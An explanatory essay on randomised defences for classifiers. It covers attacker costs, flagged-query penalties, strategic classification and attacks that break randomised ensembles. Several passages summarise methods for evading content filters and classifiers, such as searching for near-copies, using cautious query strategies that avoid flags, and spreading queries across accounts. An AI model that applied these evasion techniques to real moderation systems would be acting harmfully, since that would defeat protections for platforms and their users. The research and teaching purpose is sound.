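An attacker can undo this protection by slightly changing the input. If the function depends on every detail of an image, changing the colour of one pixel produces a new draw, and the attacker can again earn 0.08 by submitting near-copies. The defender can round the image before applying the function, so that near-copies get the same draw. But some near-copies will still round differently, and an attacker can search for them. Lee and colleagues found a similar weakness in Blacklight, whose fast comparison treated some nearly identical images as different. Coarser rounding makes such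 near-copies harder to find, but it also lets an attacker who discovers one draw use it on a wider range of inputs.

An attacker can also steal the key. If he has copies of the classifiers too, he can work out every draw in advance, and he earns 0.07 if he can't alter his inputs. If he can alter them slightly, then for each of the 20% of inputs that one of the classifiers gets wrong, he can search privately for a near-copy that will be sent to that classifier. He then succeeds on the first attempt every time and earns 0.14, twice what he would get against either classifier alone.

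Replacing the key makes a stolen key useless and stops attackers from reusing classifier mistakes that depended on the old key's random draws. But it also gives every failed input another chance, once a day if the key changes daily. These retries matter only if an attempt takes few enough resources to be worth repeating.

### Making failures expensive

The defender can also let attackers learn but charge them for it. Research on attacks usually counts all queries alike. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, argue that this misstates the attacker's cost. A social network doesn't mind if someone uploads a thousand holiday photographs, but if its filter flags several uploads as pornographic, it may restrict or close the account. They propose measuring the cost of an attack as

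$$Q_{\text{total}}\cdot c_0+Q_{\text{flagged}}\cdot c_{\text{flagged}}$$

where $Q_{\text{total}}$ and $Q_{\text{flagged}}$ are the numbers of all queries and of flagged ones, $c_0$ is the basic cost of any query and $c_{\text{flagged}}$ is the much larger extra cost of being flagged.

A penalty for flagged queries can deter an attacker who doesn't know when the classifier is wrong, but not one who does. Suppose a classifier misses 10% of malicious inputs, a successful attempt is worth 1 to the attacker, and each flagged attempt carries a penalty $\varphi$. An attacker who already knows the correctness bit submits only inputs that will get through, so he never incurs the penalty. One who doesn't know it earns $0.1-0.9\varphi$ per attempt on average and gives up if $\varphi$ is more than about 0.11. If he searches for a mistake instead, he can expect nine flagged attempts before his first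 success, and so a total penalty of $9\varphi$ to learn the bit. The penalty also does little against a malware author who tests his files on a service like AVCheck, because his failures happen there and not on a victim's computer.

Debenedetti and colleagues found that at least half the queries in existing attacks would be flagged. They redesigned several attacks to cut the number of flagged queries by a factor of between 1.5 and 7.3, but the attacker then has to send more queries that don't get flagged. The paper's title refers to a puzzle that shows why, with broken eggs standing for flagged queries. Someone has to find the highest floor of a 100-storey building from which an egg can fall without breaking. If he has plenty of eggs, he can keep halving the range and finish in seven drops, but he may break an egg on most of them. With only one egg, he has to go up one floor at a time from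 the bottom, which can take 100 drops.

The number of extra queries this caution requires varies greatly between attacks. For an attack that limits the change to each colour value, the number of flagged queries fell by a factor of 2.1 to 2.5, while the total number of queries was 2.1 to 3.4 times as high. (In another passage, the paper applies the second range only to unflagged queries.) For attacks that limit the overall size of the change, the total was 350 to 1,420 times as high. The paper's figures imply that the most extreme of these is worthwhile only if a flagged query is several thousand times as bad for the attacker as an unflagged one.

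The researchers estimate from Facebook's and Twitter's published rules that one flagged query is as bad for an attacker as 1,000 to 10,000 unflagged ones. Facebook, for example, restricts an account for a day after seven violations but lets users put 1,000 photographs in an album. The researchers also tested the first type of attack on a commercial detector of sexual images. The original version needed 225 queries, of which the detector flagged 172, and the cautious version needed 311, of which it flagged 79. If an attacker abandons each account after seven violations, the original version uses 25 accounts and the cautious version uses 12. By these figures, the cautious version is better for the attacker if a flagged query is more than about twice as bad as an unflagged one.

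Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025), in *Rewriting the Budget*, object that a very cautious attack can send a million unflagged queries for every 100 flagged ones. On X (formerly Twitter), the attacker might lose ten accounts to the flagged queries. But the site allows only 2,400 posts a day per account, so sending the rest would take about 400 accounts for a day, or ten accounts for about six weeks. They therefore designed attacks that count both kinds of query, whatever the relative weight given to flagged ones. For the same weighted total, a better attack fools the classifier with a smaller change, and they report improvements of up to 40%. The gain was even larger in one comparison, where flagged queries had 1,000 times the weight of unflagged ones and the median size of the change fell from 23.7 to 12.3. When flagged queries had only twice the weight, it fell from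 2.24 to 2.13.

A defender who looks only at flagged queries therefore lets attackers learn easily from unflagged ones. She could make unflagged queries harder to send too, but most of them come from honest users.

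## Does a cost of attacking favour randomising?

If attacks are free and there are only two labels, some deterministic classifier is at least as good as any given mixture. Yet Pinot and colleagues can start from any deterministic classifier and build a mixture that does better. Both results hold because Pinot and colleagues' attacker loses $\lambda$ for every input he alters, and the proof for free attacks fails once that loss is included. (The calculations with $\lambda$ below are illustrations, not published results.)

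### Where the threshold proof fails

The proof compares a mixture with its threshold classifiers, each of which labels an input positive if the mixture would do so with a probability above some number $\alpha$. Take one input that the mixture gets wrong with probability $p_0$ if nobody alters it, and suppose the best permitted alteration raises that probability by $g$. The attacker alters the input only if $g$ is greater than $\lambda$, so his payoff against the mixture is

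$$p_0+\max(0,\;g-\lambda)$$

Now suppose the defender draws $\alpha$ uniformly between 0 and 1, uses that threshold classifier and lets the attacker see which one it is. With probability $p_0$ the classifier is already wrong, and he earns 1 by leaving the input alone. With probability $g$ the classifier is right but he can fool it, which earns him $1-\lambda$. Otherwise he can't fool it and earns nothing. His average payoff is $p_0+g(1-\lambda)$, which exceeds his payoff against the mixture by

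$$g(1-\lambda)-\max(0,\;g-\lambda)=\min\bigl(g(1-\lambda),\;\lambda(1-g)\bigr)$$

When $\lambda=0$ the difference is zero, as in the theorem for free attacks. When $\lambda$ and $g$ both lie strictly between 0 and 1, the attacker gets more on average against the threshold classifiers than against the mixture. With $g=0.5$ and $\lambda=0.3$, for example, he gets 0.15 more.

The difference is what the attacker gains by seeing the threshold. One alteration fools every threshold classifier that he could fool on this input, so he needs the threshold only to decide whether to alter the input, not how. If he knows the threshold, he alters the input only when that will turn a right answer into a wrong one. Against the mixture he has to alter it every time or never, and if he alters it every time, some of the alterations make no difference. That matters to him only if altering the input has a cost.

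The threshold classifiers do worse than the mixture on average, but this doesn't prove that the mixture is better than every deterministic classifier, because the best threshold classifier may still do better.

### The three-point example with a cost

In the three-point example, negative inputs are at 0 and positive ones are at −1 and 1. The coin toss chooses between two threshold classifiers. One labels both ends positive, and the other, the constant classifier, labels everything negative, so the coin toss labels each end positive half the time.

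The attacker can turn every right answer into a wrong one against the classifier that labels both ends positive, so his payoff is $1-\lambda$ per input. The constant classifier is wrong on half the inputs whatever he does, so his payoff is ½ without attacking. No other deterministic classifier does better than both of these, so his payoff against the best one is $\min(\tfrac12,\,1-\lambda)$.

Against the coin toss, moving a positive input to 0 raises the chance of error from ½ to 1, and moving the negative input to either end raises it from 0 to ½, so $g$ is ½ for every input. If $\lambda$ is below ½, the attacker alters every input and earns $\tfrac34-\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is above ½, he alters nothing and earns ¼ from the errors the coin toss makes on unaltered inputs. He therefore earns less against the coin toss than against any deterministic classifier when $\lambda$ is between ¼ and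 ¾.

The table gives the attacker's payoff, followed by the share of inputs that the defence gets wrong:

| Cost of an alteration, $\lambda$ | Both ends positive | Everything negative | Coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.90 (100% wrong) | 0.50 (50% wrong) | 0.65 (75% wrong) |
| 0.3 | 0.70 (100% wrong) | 0.50 (50% wrong) | 0.45 (75% wrong) |
| 0.6 | 0.40 (100% wrong) | 0.50 (50% wrong) | 0.25 (25% wrong) |
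| 0.9 | 0.10 (100% wrong) | 0.50 (50% wrong) | 0.25 (25% wrong) |

### The attacker's expenses are not the defender's gain

At $\lambda=0.3$ the attacker scores 0.45 against the coin toss and 0.50 against the constant classifier. But the coin toss is wrong on three-quarters of the inputs, and the constant classifier is wrong on only half. The attacker scores less against the coin toss, despite causing more errors, because each input has an attack cost of 0.3. A zero-sum score counts that cost as the defender's gain, but the defender receives nothing when the attacker rents computers or uses up stolen accounts.

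The score can also be wrong in the other direction. At $\lambda=0.9$ it favours the classifier that labels both ends positive, because the attacker's net gain is only 0.1 per input. But he still attacks every input, and this classifier gets them all wrong. The coin toss scores worse but makes only a quarter as many errors.

A defender who cares only about errors should therefore prefer the constant classifier to the coin toss when $\lambda$ is below ½, and the coin toss when $\lambda$ is above ½. Pinot and colleagues' theorem is about the zero-sum score, so it doesn't guarantee that their mixture makes fewer errors. In the bell-curve example, though, the score and the error rate under attack both fell.

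### Odds that make attacks pointless

The coin toss does badly at $\lambda=0.3$ because its odds are wrong for that cost. Suppose the defender instead gives probability 0.3 (or slightly less) to the classifier that labels both ends positive, and the rest to the constant classifier. No alteration raises the chance of error by more than 0.3, so no attack is worth its cost. The defence is always right about the negative input and wrong about the positive ones 70% of the time, so its error rate is 35%, compared with 50% for the best deterministic classifier. The attacker's payoff is also lower, at 0.35.

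The same construction works for any $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. If the defender uses the classifier that labels both ends positive with probability $\lambda$, nobody gains by attacking and the error rate is $(1-\lambda)/2$. A deterministic classifier can't deter attacks in this way, because its chance of error on an input is either 0 or 1. An attacker who can change a right answer to a wrong one raises that chance by 1, so he gains by attacking at any cost below 1.

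So a cost can favour randomising even when the attacker's cost doesn't count as a gain for the defender. But the defender has to know the cost. If she sets the odds for $\lambda=0.3$ and the true cost is 0.2, every attack becomes worthwhile and the error rate rises to 65%, which is worse than the constant classifier. The same thing happens if the attacker can see the draw. A cautious defender could use lower odds, such as 15%, which would deter any attacker whose cost is at least 0.15, with an error rate of 42.5%.

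### Mixing thresholds on the attacker's reward

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio, 2016) studies a game that isn't zero-sum, because false alarms hurt the defender without benefiting the attacker. The defender doesn't know whether she faces an attacker or an ordinary user, but she knows the pattern that ordinary users' behaviour follows. An attacker who chooses behaviour $v$ gets a reward $R(v)$ and loses a fixed amount $c_d$ if the defender flags him.

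They prove that the defender needs only threshold rules, which flag any behaviour that would earn an attacker at least a certain reward. In most cases no single threshold is stable, so she has to draw one at random. The probability of each threshold is generally the increase in reward over the level below, divided by $c_d$. This makes the risk of detection rise just fast enough to cancel the extra reward. The attacker copies the distribution of ordinary users across the behaviours that the defender flags only some of the time.

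For an illustration, suppose an app store checks how many advertisements each app displays. One app in five is malicious. Its owner loses 4 if the store removes it, and each false alarm costs the store 2. In equilibrium, the two sides behave as follows:

| Advertisements | Owner's reward | Share of honest apps | Share of malicious apps | Chance of a flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few | 1 | 70% | 40% | 0 |
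| Some | 2 | 20% | 40% | 1/4 |
| Many | 3 | 10% | 20% | 1/2 |

The store flags nothing half the time, only the apps with many advertisements a quarter of the time, and the top two groups the remaining quarter. The owner of a malicious app nets 1 whichever level he chooses. Among 1,000 apps, the middle group contains 80 malicious and 160 honest ones, so by flagging it the store gains $80\times4=320$ from the malicious apps and loses $160\times2=320$ on the honest ones. The store does equally well whether or not it flags that group, so it is willing to flag it only some of the time.

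This model still counts the attacker's loss as the defender's gain. Dritsoula and colleagues defend this by interpreting the loss as income from future attacks, which a removed app can no longer carry out. In the illustration, crediting the store with this loss accounts for most of the advantage of randomising. With the credit, the store loses 1.8 per malicious app by randomising and 2.8 under the best fixed rule, which flags only apps with many advertisements. Without the credit, it loses 2.6 by randomising and 2.8 under the fixed rule, provided that the owners of malicious apps choose as in the table.

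The attacker also keeps his reward when the defender detects him. Dritsoula and colleagues think this assumption is reasonable for fake news and malicious apps, which do some of their damage before anyone reacts. They think it is unreasonable for spam, because the spammer gains nothing from a blocked message. Roussillon and Loiseau call the assumption unreasonable for bank fraud too, and drop it in their own model, where both sides still randomise.

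### When the defender cares only about accuracy

In *When Should You Defend Your Classifier?* (Samsinger, Merkle and colleagues, 2021), the defender's payoff depends on how many inputs she classifies correctly and what it costs to run the classifier, but not on the attacker's expenses. She chooses between an ordinary model and a robust one that is less accurate on unaltered inputs. The attacker controls at most a share $r_{\max}$ of the inputs and decides whether to attack them.

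An attack is worthwhile if its chance of success is above the break-even rate

$$\mu=\frac{\text{cost of an attack}+\text{penalty for failure}}{\text{reward for success}+\text{penalty for failure}}$$

If success is worth 1 and failure carries no extra penalty, $\mu$ is just $\lambda$.

Samsinger and colleagues prove that both sides randomise in the only equilibrium if two conditions hold. Attacks must succeed more often than $\mu$ against the ordinary model and less often than $\mu$ against the robust one. The attacker must also control enough inputs to make the robust model worthwhile. If the two models cost the same to run, this means that

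$$r_{\max}>\frac{\Delta_{\text{acc}}}{\Delta_{\text{acc}}+\Delta_{\text{rob}}}$$

where $\Delta_{\text{acc}}$ is the accuracy that the robust model gives up on unaltered inputs and $\Delta_{\text{rob}}$ is what it gains on attacked ones.

Suppose the ordinary model is right on 95% of unaltered inputs and 5% of attacked ones, while the robust model is right on 87% and 45%. The attacker controls half the inputs, and $\mu$ is 0.75. In equilibrium, the defender uses each model half the time, so attacks succeed 75% of the time and the attacker has no preference between attacking and not attacking. The attacker attacks one in six of all inputs, so both models are right 80% of the time and the defender has no preference between the models.

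The defender can do much better if she can commit to her odds of using each model before the attacker decides whether to attack. If she uses the ordinary model slightly less than half the time, he no longer gains by attacking, and she is right on almost 91% of inputs. Using only the robust model would also deter him, but with 87% accuracy. Using only the ordinary model would make her right just half the time, since he would attack every input he controls. If she can commit, randomising therefore raises her accuracy by nearly four percentage points over the robust model alone. If she can't, she is right on 80% of inputs and would do better if something forced her to use the robust model every time.

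Samsinger and colleagues doubt that mixed equilibria matter much in practice. They expect $\mu$ to be close to zero, because failed attacks usually go unpunished and the rewards are large compared with the running costs. In the illustration, $\mu$ must be above 0.55 before the defender has any reason to mix. They also call such equilibria very unstable, since a small change in either side's odds gives the other side a reason to stop randomising. (The same is true of matching pennies.)

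If attacking is always worthwhile, the defender only has to choose between the two models. Samsinger and colleagues advise using the ordinary model when $r_{\max}$ is at or below the limit in the formula. For two published defences of image classifiers, they put that limit at about 17% and 10%.

Their estimate of $\mu$ is based on judgement rather than measurement. It seems plausible for someone who prepares an attack on his own copy of a model, but less plausible for someone who loses an account after every few failures. Apruzzese and colleagues found that research papers rarely report how much money or labour an attack takes.

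### When people game a decision

Costs are easier to justify in strategic classification, the study of people who change their features to get a decision they want. A student may retake an admissions test, or a borrower may rearrange their debts before applying for a loan. Both will do so only if it could change the decision and is worth the trouble. Researchers usually assume that these efforts don't make anyone more qualified. Unlike an attacker, these applicants want to be accepted rather than to cause an error, and some of them are qualified.

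*The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) describes a test with scores from 1 to 100, where people with a true score of at least 50 are qualified. Raising a score by one point costs a third of what acceptance is worth. A cut-off at 52 accepts exactly the qualified people. Someone at 49 would need three more points, which would cost as much as acceptance is worth, so they don't bother. But people at 50 and 51 have to raise their scores to be accepted, even though they are already qualified.

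Suppose all scores are equally common. The wasted effort then averages 1% of the value of acceptance per applicant. The decision-maker could instead accept everyone from 51 up, two-thirds of those at 50 and one-third of those at 49. Each extra point would then raise the chance of acceptance by at most a third, which isn't enough to justify the effort, so nobody would waste effort gaming the test. However, she would make errors on 0.67% of applicants.

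Braverman and Garg define efficiency as accuracy minus the effort that qualified people waste. They prove that, with a single feature and a broad class of cost functions, the most efficient randomised classifier gives nobody a reason to change that feature. In other examples, randomising improves accuracy as well. The method is the same as in the three-point example, where the defender kept any alteration from raising the chance of error by more than the alteration cost.

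Braverman and Garg also prove that this solution works only if the decision-maker can commit to it. Once nobody games the test, she would be more accurate with a fixed cut-off at 50, but if applicants expect her to switch, they will start gaming it again. Committing is even harder when many universities judge the same applicants, because each university has little effect on how much applicants game the test. Braverman and Garg suggest making the scores noisier, for instance by restricting what the decision-maker may see. Applying a fixed cut-off to a noisy score has a similar effect to randomising, and it is easier to commit to having less information than to ignoring information one has.

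### Three ways in which mixing discourages gaming

Geary and Gouk (2025), in *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, extend the idea to any number of features and any family of classifiers. The decision-maker publishes her odds and makes a fresh draw for each person. Strategic risk, $R$, is the share of people she misjudges after they have changed their features. For an equal mixture $Q$ of classifiers $f$ and $f'$, they define

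$$\Lambda=R(f)+R(f')-2R(Q)$$

The mixture beats the best single classifier in the family if and only if $\Lambda$ is larger than the sum of the two members' excess risks. A member's excess risk is its risk minus that of the best single classifier. This condition nearly restates the definitions, much like the rule that compares the matching-penny gap with the difference between members. The paper's explanation of what makes $\Lambda$ large is more informative.

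Suppose acceptance is worth 1. Geary and Gouk identify three effects:

- **Dilution.** Someone can get past either classifier for 0.3, but getting past both would cost 1.2. He picks one, and his chance of acceptance is ½ instead of 1.
- **Deterrence.** Getting past either classifier costs 0.7, and getting past both costs more than 1. Either one alone would be worth gaming, but a half chance of acceptance isn't worth 0.7, so he does nothing.
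- **Settling.** One classifier already accepts him, and satisfying the other as well would cost 0.7. He settles for the half chance he has.

All three effects also apply to qualified people whom at least one classifier rejects. Mixing therefore helps when most of the people affected are unqualified, and the best classifiers to mix are accurate ones that people have to game in different ways.

Geary and Gouk illustrate dilution with a cluster of unqualified people between two clusters of qualified ones. They report a strategic risk of 0.61 for the best single cut-off and 0.5 for an equal mixture of two. But half the people are qualified, so a single cut-off low enough to accept everyone would also have a risk of 0.5, and the mixture has no advantage unless the family excludes such cut-offs. Their example of deterrence is more convincing. Qualified people form a ball surrounded by a ring of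 unqualified ones, and the classifiers are parabolas that differ only in direction. Each parabola has a risk of 0.43, but a mixture of two has a risk of 0.34.

They also tested mixtures of two decision trees on data about house prices, loans and credit-card fraud. The mixtures were more accurate than the best single tree by up to 15, 8 and 13 percentage points respectively, depending on the cost of gaming. The advantage disappeared when that cost was so high that nobody gamed the classifier or so low that everyone did. On the loan data, the mixture was slightly worse than the best single tree at one cost level. Using more than two trees helped little or not at all.

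Weak attacks can't explain these gains, because the best way to game a decision tree can be calculated exactly. But Geary and Gouk compared the mixtures only with single trees from the same pool, not with a rule that accepts people only if both trees do, which is also deterministic. In the four-input example, where attacks were free, a rule like this made no errors under attack, while the mixture had an error rate of 25%.

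### Hiding a fixed classifier instead

A decision-maker can also create uncertainty without randomising. *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (Hikri and Rosenfeld, 2026) studies a decision-maker who uses one fixed classifier but publishes a list of several that might be in use. The paper assumes that people are cautious and change their features only if every classifier on the list would then accept them. On artificial data, a classifier designed without accounting for gaming was 62.9% accurate. One designed to account for it, and fully disclosed, was 88.4% accurate, but it accepted many unqualified people and required a great deal of effort from qualified ones. Accuracy was 94.5% with two classifiers on the list and 99.2% with three, although in the three-classifier case the one in use was the same classifier that had scored 62.9%.

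This protection lasts only while people can't work out which classifier is real. Geary and Gouk tested two related methods of concealment by simulating applicants who share their results. On the credit-card data, hiding a fixed tree at first worked at least as well as the mixture. Within 100 shared results, the applicants knew enough to game the tree, and its accuracy fell below the mixture's. Sharing results about the mixture reveals only the odds, which the decision-maker has already published. Geary and Gouk found the same pattern for ambiguous lists, although when gaming took little effort, applicants had to probe the classifier deliberately to identify it.

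### When hiding the draw makes learning harder

The decision-makers in these models know, or can estimate, how the population behaves. *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* (Ahmadi, Blum and Yang, 2023) studies a decision-maker who has to learn from a sequence of people chosen by an adversary. It measures her regret, the number of mistakes she makes beyond those the best fixed classifier would have made on the same sequence.

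If people respond to the defender's published probabilities before she makes the draw, her regret can grow in proportion to the number of people, whatever method she uses. If they see the draw first and respond to that classifier, she can keep her regret growing more slowly than the number of people, so her extra mistakes per person shrink towards zero. She therefore does better to reveal the draw, although in matching pennies she would do better to hide it. *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (2026) likewise calls revealing the draw strictly more advantageous, and places Braverman and Garg's model among those where people respond to the probabilities.

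A likely reason is that people who see which classifier was drawn behave as if it were the only one. Her expected mistakes are then a simple average over the classifiers, as they are for Littlestone and Warmuth's program when it copies a randomly chosen expert. If people respond to the probabilities instead, changing those probabilities changes everyone's behaviour, and she can no longer predict how a mixture will perform from what she knows about each classifier separately. This doesn't contradict Braverman and Garg, whose decision-maker knows the population and its costs in advance and so has nothing to learn.

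### Fairness

Randomising can give two people with identical features different decisions. Braverman and Garg note that this may be illegal in some settings. Geary and Gouk accept that it raises questions of fairness, but argue that a strict deterministic classifier also harms people, because it deters gaming by rejecting some who are qualified, often those least able to game the system.

Zuo and Khalili (2026), in *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification*, argue that fixed cut-offs are unfair. Suppose the cut-off is 60 and people find it worthwhile to raise their score by up to 5 points. Someone at 55 makes the effort and is accepted, but someone at 54.9 doesn't try and is rejected, so two nearly identical people get opposite decisions. Zuo and Khalili prove that, under mild conditions, every deterministic cut-off that turns some people away creates such a jump, both in decisions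 and in the effort people make.

Their remedy is to draw the cut-off at random from a distribution that is nowhere too concentrated. If the cut-off is equally likely to be anywhere between 60 and 70, a 0.1-point difference in score changes the chance of acceptance by at most one percentage point. They use linear programming to find the most accurate distribution that meets the fairness limit. People in this model respond to the cut-off actually drawn, so the benefit doesn't depend on hiding the draw.

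The guarantee covers people's chances but not the decisions they receive. If the decision-maker draws a new cut-off for each person, identical applicants can get different decisions. If she draws one cut-off for everybody, identical applicants get the same decision, but there is again a sharp jump between people just above and just below the point where trying becomes worthwhile.

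## Do the measured gains survive stronger attacks?

Geary and Gouk could calculate the best way to game a decision tree. Nobody can do that for a large neural network, so experimenters run an attack algorithm and count how many inputs the network still classifies correctly. The accuracy they report is an upper limit, because a better algorithm might fool the network more often. An algorithm that works well against single networks but badly against mixtures will make mixtures look more robust than they are.

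### The 2020 result

Pinot and colleagues tested their idea on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two sets of photographs with ten and a hundred categories. They trained one network adversarially, altered the training photographs to fool it, and then trained a second network on the altered photographs with standard training. The second network learned to resist attacks on the first network, but not attacks on itself. After searching for the best odds, they used the first network for 80% of predictions and the second for 20%.

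They attacked the mixture with projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD changes a photograph in small steps, each in the direction that most increases the network's loss, a measure of how far its scores are from the right answer. After each step, it brings the photograph back within the perturbation limit. The attacker knew the odds of each network being used but not which one would be drawn, so the attack targeted an average of the two networks, weighted by those odds.

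| Defence | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, attacked | CIFAR-100, no attack | CIFAR-100, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 83% | 42% | 58% | 26% |
| Mixture | 80% | 55% | 56% | 40% |

Part of the 13-point gain on CIFAR-10 came from the choice of first network. The gain was measured against an adversarially trained network that scored 42%, but the mixture, which scored 55%, was built on another that scored 46% by itself. A mixture built on the 42% network scored 52%, so mixing added 9 or 10 points. Doubling the number of attack steps made no difference, but Pinot and colleagues warned that their method came with no guarantee and that better attacks had always been found in the past.

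Some arithmetic casts doubt on the 55%. Suppose the attacker can fool the second network on every photograph, which is usual for networks trained in the ordinary way. He can make the first network fail on 54% of photographs. On those, he aims at the first network and succeeds at least 80% of the time. On the other 46%, he aims at the second and succeeds 20% of the time. The mixture's error rate is then at least

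$$0.54\times0.8+0.46\times0.2=0.524$$

so its accuracy can't be above 47.6%. If the assumption holds, PGD must have missed alterations that would have worked.

### Why averaging misleads the attack

In *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022) explained how PGD can miss adversarial perturbations. As an illustration, an input sits at the centre of a map, and the attacker can move it by up to 1 unit in any direction. One classifier goes wrong if the input moves more than 0.9 units east, and the other if it moves more than 0.9 units north. The defender picks one by coin toss. An attacker who moves the input 1 unit east or 1 unit north succeeds half the time.

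PGD averages the two directions and moves north-east, to a point about 0.71 east and 0.71 north of the start. Both classifiers are close to making a mistake there but are still right, so the defence appears perfect. More steps or a different starting point wouldn't help, because this is where the average loss is highest. Dbouk and Shanbhag saw the same effect in a real mixture. When they ran PGD from ten random starting points and kept the result with the highest average loss, the mixture's measured accuracy rose from 61.10% to 62.95%.

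Dbouk and Shanbhag's own attack, ARC, goes through the classifiers one at a time, beginning with the one the defender uses most. For each, it estimates the shortest way across the decision boundary and adjusts the alteration in that direction. It keeps the adjustment only if the mixture's expected accuracy doesn't rise. For mixtures of linear classifiers with two labels, they prove that ARC always finds a damaging alteration if one exists and all the classifiers were right beforehand. ARC may not find the most damaging one, and the proof doesn't extend to neural networks, where ARC treats the curved boundary as straight at each step.

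They trained new mixtures by the 2020 method and attacked them both ways. The table shows the percentage of images still classified correctly:

| Images | Single network, PGD | Mixture, averaged PGD | Mixture, ARC | Single network, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 45.66 | 61.10 | 40.71 | 42.36 |
| CIFAR-100 | 22.29 | 33.37 | 17.45 | 18.36 |
| ImageNet (larger photographs) | 24.33 | 35.92 | 19.54 | 21.03 |
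| SVHN (house numbers) | 53.55 | 65.99 | 52.01 | 49.01 |

The apparent gains of 11 to 15 points disappeared. Dbouk and Shanbhag conclude that the mixtures are more vulnerable than a single network, but they compare the mixture under ARC with the single network under PGD. The last two columns give a fairer comparison, in which the mixture is 0.9 to 1.7 points worse on three datasets and 3 points better on SVHN.

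The SVHN result can't be right, though. The attacker could fool the second network on every image, and ARC fooled the first on 51% of them. By the same arithmetic as before, the mixture's accuracy can be at most about 49% at the odds used, roughly 90 to 10, and at most 50% at any odds. But the mixture's accuracy under ARC was 52%, so ARC misses damaging alterations too.

In another test, Dbouk and Shanbhag took three networks that other researchers had trained to have different weaknesses. Each network failed completely when attacked directly, but withstood about 87% of attacks designed for one of the others. If the attacker could only reuse those attacks, a random pick among the three would be right about 58% of the time. Its accuracy was 43.36% under averaged PGD and 14.88% under ARC. Some alterations fooled several networks at once, so testing whether attacks designed for one network carry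 over to another isn't enough to establish a matching-penny gap.

### How much a mixture could gain

The same two researchers then asked what a well-designed mixture could achieve. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, list the members in order of adversarial risk, from the lowest, $R_1$, to the highest, $R_M$, and prove that

$$R(\text{mixture})\ \ge\ \min_{k}\frac{R_k}{k}$$

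The reason is clearest when the defender picks among $k$ members with equal odds. On any input where the attacker can fool at least one member, he succeeds with probability at least $1/k$. He can fool the weakest member on a share $R_k$ of inputs, so the mixture's risk is at least $R_k/k$.

With two members, mixing can therefore help only if the second has less than twice the risk of the first. Dbouk and Shanbhag write that the 2020 defence fails a condition of this kind, but the defence's main CIFAR-10 figures satisfy the one above. Its two members have risks of 54% and 100%, so a mixture could have a risk as low as 50%, but no mixing probabilities could have produced the reported accuracy of 55%.

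Under free attacks, a defender with two classifiers does best by either choosing between them with equal probability or always using the same one. A search that settles on a 90 to 10 split therefore suggests that the attack isn't working properly. When Dbouk and Shanbhag repeated the search with ARC, accuracy was highest when the defender always used the first network.

Their improved training method, BARRE, avoids the useless second network. It trains the first network adversarially and starts each new one as a copy of the last. It then trains the new network on attacks against the whole mixture, including the new member, and regularly recalculates the best odds. They tested it on CIFAR-10 with ARC, alongside mixtures of networks trained adversarially and independently of each other:

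| Type of network | Single network | Mixture, trained independently | Mixture, BARRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 (5 in mixture) | 41.99% | 45.77% | 47.35% |
| MobileNetV1 (5 in mixture) | 46.22% | 49.57% | 49.91% |
| ResNet-18 (4 in mixture) | 48.72% | 51.43% | 52.13% |

These gains are more believable than those of 2020, because the researchers measured them with an attack designed for mixtures. Accuracy on unaltered photographs also rose. But between 70% and 91% of the improvement came from simply training several robust networks and picking one at random. The gains are also far below the theoretical limit. If all four ResNet-18 networks had the same risk as the first, about 51%, a mixture's risk could in theory be as low as 13%. The measured risk was 48%, presumably because one alteration often fools several members. And since ARC can miss alterations, the true gains may be smaller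 than the measured three to five points.

A deterministic defence that averaged the scores of four ResNet-18 networks had an accuracy of 52.15% under attack, almost the same as BARRE's mixture. On unaltered photographs its accuracy was 85.07%, compared with 83.54% for the mixture, but it needed four times as much computation for each prediction. So the experiment makes a reasonable case for using mixtures on devices with little computing power, but it does not suggest that mixtures are more robust.

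### Random changes to the input

Many defences use a single network and randomly rotate, crop or blur the input before classifying it. Researchers generally assumed that standard attacks would fail against such defences unless the attacker averaged each step over many random draws. In 2022 Gao, Shumailov and colleagues, in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, tested this assumption on five published defences that others had already broken by averaging. They switched the averaging off and, in most cases, let the attack take smaller steps or more of them. It still succeeded 96.1% to 100% of the time. Against one defence, it used 200 gradient calculations, compared with 30,000 for the earlier attack.

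The defences weren't random enough to disrupt the attack. Each step used a new random draw, so the draws largely averaged out over the attack. With stronger noise, averaging several draws at each step began to help the attacker. But heavy randomisation also makes the network misclassify ordinary inputs, so the defender has to retrain it on randomised ones. As the network learns to ignore the randomness, the defence stops protecting it.

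Gao and colleagues illustrate this with the same two bell curves as in the earlier example. The defence adds a random number to each input, with an average of 1. The table applies their formulas to a random number with a standard deviation of 1 and an attacker who can move inputs by 0.5:

| Defence | Right, no attack | Right, under attack | Share of right answers that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |
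| Random number added | 71.1% | 60.9% | 85.7% |
| Random number added, classifier adjusted | 76.0% | 63.8% | 83.9% |
| As above, with a very large vote | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |

The random defence gives fewer right answers under attack than no defence. It looks better in the last column, which Gao and colleagues use to measure robustness, only because it already misclassifies many of the inputs that an attacker could have flipped. Adjusting the classifier and taking a vote restores its accuracy and removes the apparent robustness. Gao and colleagues found the same pattern in a real defence that combines up to six random transformations. After retraining, the network correctly classified more than 90% of unattacked photographs, and attacks succeeded almost every time.

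### Running the defence with fixed noise

Lucas and colleagues tested what randomness contributes by removing it from three defences. The attacker had full knowledge of the network. For randomised smoothing, the fixed and random versions were equally accurate under attack once the vote included about five noisy copies of the image. For a defence that shifts noisy images towards more typical ones, the two versions were nearly identical throughout.

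DiffPure, which adds noise and then removes it, was different. With one fixed noise pattern, it kept 67% accuracy under attack. Alternating between two patterns raised this to 83%, and with three or more it did as well as the original random version, which scored 88%. Lucas and colleagues conclude that most of the robustness comes from the noise removal, since the version with one fixed pattern kept about three-quarters of the random version's accuracy.

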